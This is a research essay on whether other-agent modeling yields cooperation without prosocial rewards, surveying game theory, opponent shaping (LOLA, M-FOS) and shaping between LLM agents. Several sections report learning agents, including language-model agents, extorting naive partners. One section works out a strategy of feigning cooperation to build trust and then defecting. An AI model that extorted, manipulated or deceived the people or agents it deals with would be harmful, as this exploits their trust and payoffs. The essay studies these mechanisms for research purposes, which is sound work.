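# Do cooperation gains from modeling other agents depend on prosocial rewards?

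## Background: models of others, objectives and social dilemmas

Other-modeling is the prediction of another agent's actions, goals, beliefs or learning from observable evidence. People do this routinely, and programmers have built it into chess engines, poker players, negotiation software and robot soccer teams. An agent that predicts others well can help them, coordinate with them or exploit them by using their predictability to gain at their expense. The skill itself may therefore be neutral, with any good or harm coming from the agent's motives. We need both calculation and experiments to determine whether that is right, and whether modeling others improves cooperation only among agents with some reason to care about each other.

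*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed interaction history and predicts some property of that agent, such as its next action, its goals or its general type. The prediction can be crude. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player assumes, without considering the other's mental states, that the other will keep choosing each move as often as it has so far.

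Theory of mind means modeling other agents by attributing mental states to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions among these states. In the usual example, which *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya et al., 2025) repeats, a person looks for an object that somebody else moved while they were out. An observer with theory of mind expects the person to look where they believe the object is, even though the observer knows it is somewhere else.

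Much of the early work concerned competitive games such as chess, which is why many researchers still say "opponent modelling". But Albrecht and Stone mention two different uses for a model of a chess player's weaknesses. A playing program can exploit the weaknesses and do better than it would by assuming a perfect opponent. A tutoring program could use the same model to point them out to the player.

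### The predictor and the objective

The chess example suggests cutting an agent into two parts. One is a predictor, which in a simple two-player game only has to supply a number p, the probability that the partner will cooperate. The other is an objective, the quantity the agent tries to maximize:

objective = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

The social weight w sets how much the partner's payoff counts in the agent's objective. The agent is selfish when w is zero, prosocial when it is positive, and hostile when it is negative, meaning it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the partner's. More generally, a prosocial reward is any reward term that rises with others' welfare or with the fairness of the outcome. The agent takes p from the predictor, calculates the expected objective for each action, and chooses the action with the higher value.

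Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) build agents this way in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. They use slightly different notation, weighting the agent's own payoff by 1 − λ and the partner's by λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. So w equals λ/(1 − λ), and the agent weights both payoffs equally when λ = 0.5, or w = 1.

### Two one-shot games

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent is tempted to act in a way that leaves the group worse off. In the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. For example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defected, the defector would get 5 and the cooperator 0.

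An agent that cooperates can expect 3p for itself and 5 − 2p for its partner. If it defects, it can expect 1 + 4p for itself and 1 − p for the partner. Cooperating therefore costs the agent 1 + p and gives the partner 4 − p, and the agent should cooperate when

w > (1 + p)/(4 − p).

The right-hand side runs from 1/4, when the partner is certain to defect, to 2/3, when the partner is certain to cooperate. (Albarracin and colleagues get the same boundary in their units, λ = (p + 1)/5, which runs from 0.2 to 0.4.) A selfish agent defects whatever p is, and an agent with w above 2/3 cooperates whatever p is, so even a perfect predictor would not change what either does. Prediction matters only when w is between 1/4 and 2/3.

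An agent with w = 1/2, which is inside that band, cooperates with partners it expects to defect and defects on partners it expects to cooperate. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers its own by only 1 and raises its partner's by 4. Suppose half of all partners cooperate. If the agent can't tell which, it cooperates with everyone, and its partners average 4 points. With perfect foresight, it defects on the cooperators, which lowers its partners' average to 2.5 and the pair's total from 5.5 to 5, even though the agent is mildly prosocial.

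In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a selfish agent will cooperate if it is confident enough that its partner will too. Two hunters each choose stag, which takes both of them to catch, or hare, which either can catch alone. They get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, a selfish agent expects 4p from stag and 2 + p from hare, so it hunts stag when p > 2/3. An agent that also puts weight w on its partner's payoff hunts stag when p > (2 − w)/(3 + 3w), which lowers the threshold to 1/6 at w = 1. The threshold is still above zero there because hunting stag while the partner hunts hare reduces the pair's total from 4 to 3.

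Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, have useful names for the difference. Greed is the temptation to exploit a partner who cooperates, and fear is the worry about being the one who gets exploited. The Stag Hunt has only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. A good predictor can cure fear by identifying reliable partners. It does nothing for greed in a single round, since a reliable partner is simply a safer target. (Repeated play, where the partner can retaliate, changes the selfish agent's calculation.)

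In the Stag Hunt, whether a selfish agent's better model helps its partners depends on what the agent would have done without it. If half of all partners hunt stag, a selfish agent that can't tell them apart hunts hare, averaging 2.5 and leaving its partners with 1. With perfect prediction it matches each partner's choice and both sides average 3, so the partners gain far more than the agent. But if four in five partners hunt stag, the uninformed agent already hunts stag, averaging 3.2 to its partners' 3.8. Perfect prediction then mainly lets it avoid hunting stag when its partner hunts hare, and those partners lose the advantage of hunting hare alone. Both sides average 3.6, which raises the total but leaves the partners slightly worse off.

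Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, prove that in a broad class of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who has it. One side's better model therefore cannot help the other side. In other games, more information can hurt everybody. In their example, two players guess the color of a card, one after the other. They win $2 each if they make the same guess, while a player who alone is right wins $6. If neither knows the color, the later player picks the opposite of the earlier one and both expect $3. If both know it, both name the true color and get $2. The example concerns information about a card rather than a partner's intentions, but it shows that better-informed players do not necessarily end up better off.

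### Cleanup and Harvest

Real cooperation involves more than a single choice between two options, so much of the work on learning agents uses two small video games, Cleanup and Harvest. In both, agents move around a grid and learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error guided by reward. In the versions Hughes and colleagues describe, five agents play at a time, each sees only the squares near it, and each apple is worth 1 point to the agent that eats it.

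In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability one half at every step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches 40%. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so agents can't collect any until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no points and keeps the cleaner away from the field. Each agent would do best to stay among the apples while the others clean, but if they all do that, none of them earns anything.

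In Harvest, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is zero with no apples within two squares, 0.5% with one, 2% with two, and 5% with three or more. Once the last apple in a patch is taken, the patch stays empty for the rest of the episode. The agent that eats an apple gets all of the benefit, but everyone shares the loss, so a group that eats quickly soon runs out of apples.

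In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that fines another agent 50 points. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) uses the same two games, on grids of 25 by 18 squares for Cleanup and 38 by 16 for Harvest, with episodes of 1,000 steps. So restraint early in an episode may produce rewards hundreds of steps later, probably for another agent.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated how much concern for others would solve seven-player versions of these dilemmas. They had each agent keep a share of its own reward and split the rest equally among the other six, and they lowered the share it kept until agents that had started out selfish reached the best group results. This happened at a social weight w of about 0.4 in Harvest and about 0.5 in Cleanup. These are rough figures,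 based on five training runs per setting and a coarse set of weights. Because w applies to each of the six others, a w of 0.4 gives them a combined weight 2.4 times the weight on oneself.

The usual score in these experiments is collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a clear signal of how well agents have learned to cooperate. They argue, reasonably, that even an exploited agent in these games earns more than it would in a group with more defectors. Hughes and colleagues, however, say that no single number can track a group with mixed incentives. Alongside collective return, they report an equality score based on the Gini coefficient, the average time at which rewards arrive, and, for Cleanup, the amount of waste that agents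 remove.

The extra measures are useful because collective return doesn't show how rewards are divided. Five agents with 100 points each have the same collective return as four agents with 125 and one with nothing, but the equality score is 1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. In one of the Cleanup groups that Willis and colleagues trained, an agent became a full-time cleaner and ate no apples. It received a share of the others' apples under the sharing rule, but the total number of apples eaten would be the same if it had received none. Fines also distort collective return, because each one removes 51 points from the total. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues saw groups that managed their apples well but lost much of what they earned to fines.

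A low return may not reflect selfishness either. In the Harvest runs of Willis and colleagues, seven agents sharing their rewards still collected less than a single trained agent could collect alone, because they got in each other's way. The same researchers tried a mushroom-gathering game that looked like a social dilemma, and agents trained in it from scratch for their own reward behaved selfishly. The group-friendly mushrooms were in fact the better choice even for a selfish agent, but the payoff came so late that the learning algorithm missed it. The score alone would not have shown that the problem was a failure of learning rather than the agents' motives.

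### What "motive-neutral" can mean

Theory of mind is motive-neutral if its effect on others depends on the objective it serves and not on the skill itself. That is still loose enough to cover three separate claims:

1. A predictor contains no preference between outcomes.
2. The objective decides whether better modeling helps or harms others.
3. Cooperation gains from modeling require a prosocial objective.

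Somebody could accept the claim about predictors and reject the other two, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for all.

A predictor contains no preferences by construction when a designer writes it as a separate module that outputs p. When one neural network both predicts and chooses, or when the predictor is a person, whether it contains preferences is an empirical question. A test can change only the goal and check whether the predictor still works equally well and makes the same predictions. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults*. Four-year-olds had to mislead an experimenter about which cup held some stickers, either to win a sticker for themselves alone or to win one each for both players. The task was otherwise identical, and the younger children did better when both players stood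 to win. If this result holds up, skill and motive are harder to separate in a child than in a program, but a difference in how well children use the skill doesn't show that the skill itself contains a preference.

Testing the claim that the objective decides between help and harm requires measuring the partner's payoff, which collective return does not provide. The experimenter would keep the objective fixed, improve the model, see whether the partner gains or loses, and then repeat this with other values of w. The one-shot games show why the rest of the set-up must also stay fixed. A selfish agent's foresight helped its partners in one population of stag hunters and slightly lowered their payoffs in another, and an agent with w = 1/2 harmed its partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The objective mattered in each case, but so did the game and the agent's behavior before it had the model.

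One solid case of selfish agents cooperating more because they model each other would refute the claim that gains from modeling require a prosocial objective. The Stag Hunt already provides such a case if hunting stag counts as cooperation. The claim is still worth debating for games with greed, where an agent can do better for itself by defecting on a cooperative partner. Among these games, the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma supports the claim. But it is also the least favorable setting for a selfish agent with a good model, because nothing the agent does now can affect what its partner does next.

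### The four-way comparison

The cleanest test of whether modeling others needs a prosocial objective to produce cooperation trains four kinds of agent: selfish without a model of others, selfish with one, prosocial without one, and prosocial with one. If the objective is needed, adding the model should increase cooperation among the prosocial agents but not the selfish ones. Studies often leave out one or two of the four. Comparing only selfish agents without a model to prosocial agents with one cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the objective. Leaving out only the prosocial agent without a model is a less obvious mistake, since the prosocial objective alone might have produced the cooperation.

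Albarracin and colleagues come close to the full design. In their main comparison, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, selfish agents cooperated with each other in 0% of rounds with or without a learned model of the partner, and agents with both the learned model and λ = 0.6 did so in 95%. The prosocial agent without the learned model is missing there, but a separate sweep over λ fills the gap:

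| λ (equivalent w) | Mutual cooperation, simple partner model | Mutual cooperation, learned partner model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 (0.43) | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 (0.67) | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 (1) | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 (2.33) | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The learned model makes a difference only where the one-shot payoffs allow it to, and above that range concern for the partner is enough to produce cooperation. This result depends on the payoffs more than it appears to. The agents planned only one round ahead, so the payoffs already determined that selfish agents would defect. The agents in the left-hand column still predicted their partner in a simpler way, so that column isn't a true "no model" condition. Turning on the learned model also gave agents a bonus for learning about their partner, so the difference between the columns doesn't reflect prediction alone.

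Ablations, which remove one component and keep the rest, often have this problem. A neural network that receives other agents' positions and actions may learn to anticipate them even without a component labeled as a model. Jaques and colleagues addressed part of this problem well when they tested a reward for influencing others. Their control agents received information about others' actions, even when those others were out of view, but got no influence reward. This separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the information. However, the influence reward is not prosocial, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way.

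An experimenter can tell a language model what motive to have. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless and combined each motive with five styles of reasoning, from none to explicit reasoning about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions. The models played 2,700 ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or refuses. The study covers more combinations of motive and reasoning than most, but its main score measures how closely each agent matches what people expect of its assigned character. A greedy proposer therefore scores well by opening with a demand for at least 70% of the money.

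## Self-interested agents that model others

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent defects whatever it predicts its partner will do. Repeated play changes that, because the partner's later moves can depend on what the agent does now. Suppose two players repeat the game with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0), and each values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point in this one.

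One possible partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever. Cooperating with this partner is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. If the partner instead always cooperates, cooperating is still worth 30, but defecting is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. A selfish agent with an accurate model therefore cooperates with the retaliator and exploits the unconditional cooperator. The agent doesn't have to be especially patient, since cooperating with the retaliator is better whenever a point in the next round is worth more than half a point now.

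As in the Stag Hunt, the effect on partners depends on what the agent would have done without the model. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of partner apart should cooperate with everyone if more than 5/9 of them retaliate, and otherwise defect on everyone. If half of them retaliate, it defects, and its partners average 4.5. With an accurate model, it cooperates with only the retaliators, which raises that average to 15. If four in five partners retaliate, the uninformed agent already cooperates with everyone, and they all get 30. An accurate model then lets it identify the remaining fifth and defect on them, which leaves them with 0 and lowers the average to 24. The agent itself gains from the model in both cases.

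So modeling other agents can by itself make a selfish agent cooperate more, even in a game with greed. In theory, then, cooperation gains from modeling don't require a prosocial objective. It is harder to determine whether agents that learn from experience ever learn to cooperate this way, and what happens to their partners if they do.

A self-interested agent also has to model how its partner will respond to its actions. Freire, Arsiwalla and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control*, built a "Rational" agent that predicts its partner's next action and chooses the response with the highest payoff in that round. With their payoffs, this agent matches its partner in the Stag Hunt and does the opposite of its partner in Hawk-Dove, where mutual defection is the worst result for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always defects, however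 accurate its predictions are. It does not predict how its move will affect what the partner does later. The selfish agents of Albarracin and colleagues, which planned one round ahead, had the same limitation.

An agent can lose many points by testing how a partner responds. If it defects once to test the permanent retaliator, it loses 16 of its 30 points. It loses only 0.7 by testing a partner that plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, because that partner cooperates again after the agent cooperates once. Forgiving partners are therefore easier to learn about and to tell from partners who would never retaliate.

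### Shaping a partner's learning

These partners follow a fixed rule, but most learning agents adjust their behavior between sets of games. A "naive learner" does this to raise its own return and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting on each other.

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns or adapts. An early and influential method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that set the two agents' behavior, V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The two learning rules for agent 1 are:

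naive learner: change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

LOLA: change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ is agent 1's own step size, and η is the step size it assumes for agent 2. The extra term arises because agent 1 optimizes how well it will do after agent 2 takes one naive learning step, η∇₂V₂. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains from each possible change in agent 2's behavior, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's behavior alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product pushes agent 1 toward behavior that teaches agent 2 to do things that benefit agent 1.

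Agent 1 still maximizes its own return, V₁. The partner's return, V₂, appears in this rule only because the partner's learning follows V₂, so agent 1 needs it to predict the partner's next step.

A simplified case shows what the extra term does. Foerster and colleagues gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one defected. With these payoffs, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. The agent cooperates with probability a + rq, where a is the cooperation it offers regardless and r is how strongly it responds to the partner's cooperation in the previous round. Ignoring discounting, the average payoffs per round are:

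V₁ = −2 − (a + rq) + 2q

V₂ = −2 − q + 2(a + rq)

With q fixed, raising either a or r lowers V₁, so a naive learner reduces both and ends up defecting. A LOLA agent accounts for how its partner's learning will change q. The partner gains 2r − 1 from each unit of extra cooperation, so its incentive depends on r but not on a. The extra term in the LOLA agent's gradient is therefore zero for a and 2η(2 − r) for r, while the direct effect of raising r is −q. With q = 0.5 and r = 0, the extra term outweighs the direct effect if η is above 1/8, and the agent becomes more responsive. Once r exceeds 1/2, the partner gains by cooperating, and a naive partner starts learning to do so. The LOLA agent thus has a reason to reciprocate cooperation but not to cooperate unconditionally.

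LOLA agents did learn something close to this. In 50 training runs against copies of themselves, they averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for pairs of naive learners, and Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of their strategies as tit-for-tat. In a separate set of runs, a self-interested LOLA agent paired with a naive learner got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54. The LOLA agent gained more, but both did better than two naive learners, who got −1.99 each.

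Foerster and colleagues also made the agents' models of each other less accurate without changing their objective. They used the Coin Game, in which two players, red and blue, get a point for any coin they pick up, but if a player picks up a coin of the other's color, the other player loses two points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color. LOLA agents with direct access to each other's parameters took their own color about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate those parameters from the other's behavior, this dropped to about 60%. In this game, cooperation among selfish agents depended on how accurately they could model each other.

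However, each LOLA agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant": a LOLA agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped itself. This mistake did little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a lot in a version of Chicken in which two players drive at each other and lose 100 points each if neither swerves. LOLA agents learned to go straight to teach the other player to swerve, and pairs of them averaged about −86.

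### Extortion

LOLA considers only its partner's near future. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which looks further ahead by treating a series of 100 games as one long game. After each game, the partner updates its behavior in its usual way and M-FOS chooses its next policy. Training rewards M-FOS for its own total score over the series. M-FOS has no access to the partner's learning rule, although in the simple games it can see the partner's current policy. It learns by trial and error which policies lead the partner to act in ways that raise M-FOS's score.

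Lu and colleagues paired several learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
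| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Every agent here is selfish, but a naive learner does best against LOLA and worst against M-FOS. A modest ability to shape others helped the partner, and a greater one hurt it. (The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because LOLA knows exactly how its partner learns and M-FOS does not. The main advantage of M-FOS is that it plans much further ahead.)

The naive learner's −2.14 is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS caused this by playing something like tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switching back and forth between harsher policies. The learner adjusted in small steps and never caught up.

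The win over LOLA depended on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues used two optimization methods and reported the better result for each pairing. The −0.73 came from a genetic algorithm. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA got −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost full cooperation. The objective and the partner were the same in both cases, so whether M-FOS exploited LOLA or cooperated with it depended on how well the search went.

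When M-FOS faced a partner that always found the best response to its next policy, it settled on a strategy close to extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. They proved that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix the relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs in its own favor, whatever the other player does.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, an extortionate player can make its gain above the mutual-defection payoff exactly three times its partner's. It does so by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating with a defector, 7/26 after defecting on a cooperator, and 0 after mutual defection. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1 per round. If the partner always cooperates, the player averages about 3.73 and the partner about 1.91. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating,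 even though it gains less than the player. Partners that adapt only to raise their own payoff will learn to do this.

The extortioner can also demand a larger multiple. As the multiple grows, the partner's payoff from full cooperation falls toward 1, so the partner has less reason to learn to cooperate. An extortioner that demands a large multiple may therefore wait a long time for its gains.

An extortioner needs only the four probabilities to play, not a model of its partner. To find such a strategy, M-FOS needed experience of how partners respond, but once found, the strategy is simple enough to write down in a line. It is therefore risky to infer from exploitation that the exploiter is modeling anyone.

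### When both sides can shape

Selfish agents that can extort naive partners through shaping may not cooperate with each other. In the example above, two extortioners who stick to their strategies both end up with 1 per round, the same as if they had defected from the start. M-FOS agents cooperated with copies of themselves only after a training schedule that paired them with naive learners at first and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes M-FOS as commonly exploiting naive learners when it trains against them, but learning to reciprocate when it trains against itself.

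Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained how self-interested agents can learn to cooperate. Their "learning-aware" agents maximize their own return over many games and remember earlier ones, so they can see how a partner changes. Against naive learners, these agents learned extortion, even if they started out always defecting. When two trained extortioners then played each other and kept learning, each one's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more, so both moved from extortion to cooperation.

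Cooperation depended on the mix of training partners. Learning-aware agents that trained against both naive learners and each other came to cooperate with each other. When they trained only against each other, they all defected. No agent in such a group could observe another learning during a series of games, so its experience contained no evidence that its own behavior could change a partner's. In the mixed groups, cooperation started because the naive learners were short-sighted and any agent could extort them.

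The same analysis explained LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking some naive learning steps from the partner's current policy. After a few steps, the simulated partner still behaves much like the real one, which is itself a shaper. After many steps, it behaves like an ordinary naive learner, so both LOLA agents try to extort a naive learner when each is actually facing another shaper. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and got little reward when they looked many steps ahead. One of the policies learned by looking many steps ahead did extort a new naive learner when the two were paired.

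Meulemans and colleagues also found that agents have to credit their actions with the right consequences. Naive learners usually update after a batch of many parallel games, so one action in one game has only a small effect on the update. But the update then changes the partner's behavior in all of those games. An algorithm that misses this puts too much weight on the current game and too little on the partner's future behavior. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same neural network with the M-FOS rule, which has this flaw, the whole group defected. (Lu and colleagues had calculated returns exactly in their simple games and avoided the problem.)

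In a two-player version of Cleanup, the learning-aware agents exploited naive partners by getting them to do more than their share of the cleaning. These partners still earned more than naive partners of agents trained with other shaping methods, because the river was cleaner and the players spent less time freezing each other with a beam. When learning-aware agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly.

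### Inferring the partner during play

In work up to 2024, researchers had to make some agents fast learners and others slower learners that shaped them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can fill both roles. Its agents use sequence models, which are neural networks that take in the whole history of a game. Such a network can adapt to a partner within a single game, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and large language models do it as well.

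Each agent maximized its own return in a Prisoner's Dilemma lasting 100 rounds. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against partners with randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner it had. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under two training methods. One explicitly predicts what will happen next and simulates 15 rounds ahead. The other has no separate predictor and reinforces actions that lead to higher returns.

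Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. It learned to identify its partner during the game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its readiness to adapt.
3. They let two of these extortioners train against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, first within games and then through training.

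The last stage was less reliable with the method that lacks a predictor. Some pairs using that method started to cooperate but later went back to defecting, although agents that trained in the full mixture from the start did not have this problem.

The most surprising result came from telling the agents who their partners were. Weis and colleagues gave each agent the exact strategy of any fixed partner, or a signal that it faced another learner. The agents had strictly more information than before, and they ended up defecting on each other. They no longer needed to adapt during the game to find out who they were facing, so there was nothing for the other learner to shape. Removing the fixed-strategy partners had the same effect. (For the method with a predictor, that second test also removed fixed-strategy games from the initial training data, so it changed two things at once.)

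This is strong evidence against a simple rule that better models produce more cooperation. The cooperation depended on agents being uncertain about their partners and therefore open to influence. Partway through training, agents that identified a partner as playing a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat usually defected against it.

These agents predict behavior and learning, but nothing in their design represents a partner's beliefs or desires, so "theory of mind" overstates what they do. Information about others is also not enough by itself for cooperation. The control agents of Jaques and colleagues had this information, but their training didn't credit them for how their actions changed what others learned.

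### Shaping between language models

The same mechanisms work in language models, at least small ones. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on a model with about two billion parameters. One agent in each pair updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games in a row and saw a running count of past outcomes.

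In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 per round each, the payoff for mutual defection. A selfish shaper earned 3.96, while its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly stopped. Partners that started out more cooperative fared slightly worse. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the game so far did not turn it into a shaper, so that information alone doesn't explain the shaper's result.

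In a repeated Stag Hunt, though, the selfish shaper benefited its partner. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stag and earned 3.96. The shaper's objective and method were the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt it had nothing to gain by betraying a cooperative partner.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it did best when both players cooperated, while its partner kept the ordinary payoffs. All of these pairs reached mutual cooperation, and the partner earned 2.86 instead of 0.10. But when they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs (w = 1), the shaper cooperated and its partner defected at equilibrium, because a shaper that values its partner's points as much as its own has little reason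 to avoid being exploited.

In these very simple games, the agents chose between two symbols and could not talk. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) includes a game that requires conversation. Two players privately learn how much they value some coins, exchange messages, and then each propose a split. The paper also uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its name and usual labels removed, and a game of dividing hats, books and balls.

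Language models usually begin with fairly cooperative habits, which they pick up from human text and later training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards made them greedy in all three games. The resulting agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, when it ran with low reasoning effort. Piche and colleagues got better results from a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than the agent would normally expect. Ordinary training reinforces an action at time t in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses:

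A₁ₜ + βγ A₂ₜ × (discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages)

A₂ₜ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the agent has been doing well recently, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

The rule follows from selfish maximization, assuming that the partner tends to choose actions with higher value to itself, although the multiplier on A₂ₜ closely resembles a social weight whose sign depends on past interactions. The Bayesian Reciprocator puts conditional concern for a partner into the objective. Two agents could therefore reward and punish a partner in the same way, and an observer could not tell from that behavior which one cared about the partner.

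Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved toward cooperation. This is better evidence that cooperation survives a change of partner than a good score between two copies of the same agent. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, which a competitor might not want to share, but the trained agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

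### Negotiation and deception

Partners don't always need repeated play to protect themselves. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, simulated a negotiation game called Colored Trails, in which one player can turn down a bad offer. Three players start in the middle of a five-by-five board of colored tiles, each with a goal tile and four colored chips. To move onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of that color. A player who reaches the goal earns 50 points, one who falls short loses 10 points per remaining tile, and each unused chip is worth 5.

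Two of the players, the allocator and the competitor, simultaneously offer to trade chips with the third, the responder. She accepts whichever offer gives her the most, or refuses both. In one example, the allocator would score −15 with his own chips and the responder −5 with hers. The allocator offers to swap all their chips, which would give him 50 and her 55. The competitor offers a trade that would give him 55 and her 50. She takes the allocator's offer because it gives her 5 more points.

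The simplest negotiator in these simulations has no theory of mind and learns from experience which offers responders tend to accept. A first-order negotiator puts itself in the other players' positions, works out what they want, and predicts both the responder's choice and the competitor's offer. A second-order negotiator also considers that the competitor may be modeling other players in the same way.

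The negotiator, the competitor and the responder each try to maximize their own score. Yet a negotiator who understands the responder's goals will see that he has to offer her something she wants, and more if the competitor is likely to bid high. Because she can always refuse, she never does worse than she would without a trade. But she might have done even better with a negotiator who couldn't predict the competitor's bid and offered more than he needed to, just to be safe.

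De Weerd and colleagues found that theory of mind helped negotiators little when the board, chips and goals stayed the same, since they could learn what worked by repetition. When the board, chips and goals changed from game to game, past offers were a poor guide, and negotiators with theory of mind scored higher. Theory of mind was useful because another agent's goals explain its behavior even in new situations. The higher scores show a benefit to the agent that has theory of mind, but are not by themselves evidence that it made the negotiations more cooperative.

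Once agents model each other's models, they can also gain by creating a false impression. Suppose a partner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates in the first round, decides from the agent's first move whether to trust it, and never reconsiders. A selfish agent that defects from the start gets 14 points. A selfish agent that understands how the partner will form its opinion can cooperate once, exactly as a real cooperator would, and then defect in every later round. It gets 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout, and leaves the partner with only 3.

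The trick stops working if the partner keeps updating its opinion. A partner that defects forever after the first betrayal makes honest cooperation the best policy again, as long as another round is always likely. If both know which round is the last, the agent can cooperate until that round and then defect. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues did something similar with naive learners, defecting rarely in the early games and exploiting them toward the end of the series. I hesitate to call that deception, since a naive learner has no beliefs about its partner to falsify, but the effect on the learner's payoff is much the same.

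### Retaliating, adapting and modeling back

When a selfish agent models others well, the outcome depends mostly on what its partner can do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the same selfish objective in each case, a partner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, one that adapts to the extortion strategy above gets about 1.91, and one that retaliates reliably gets 3.

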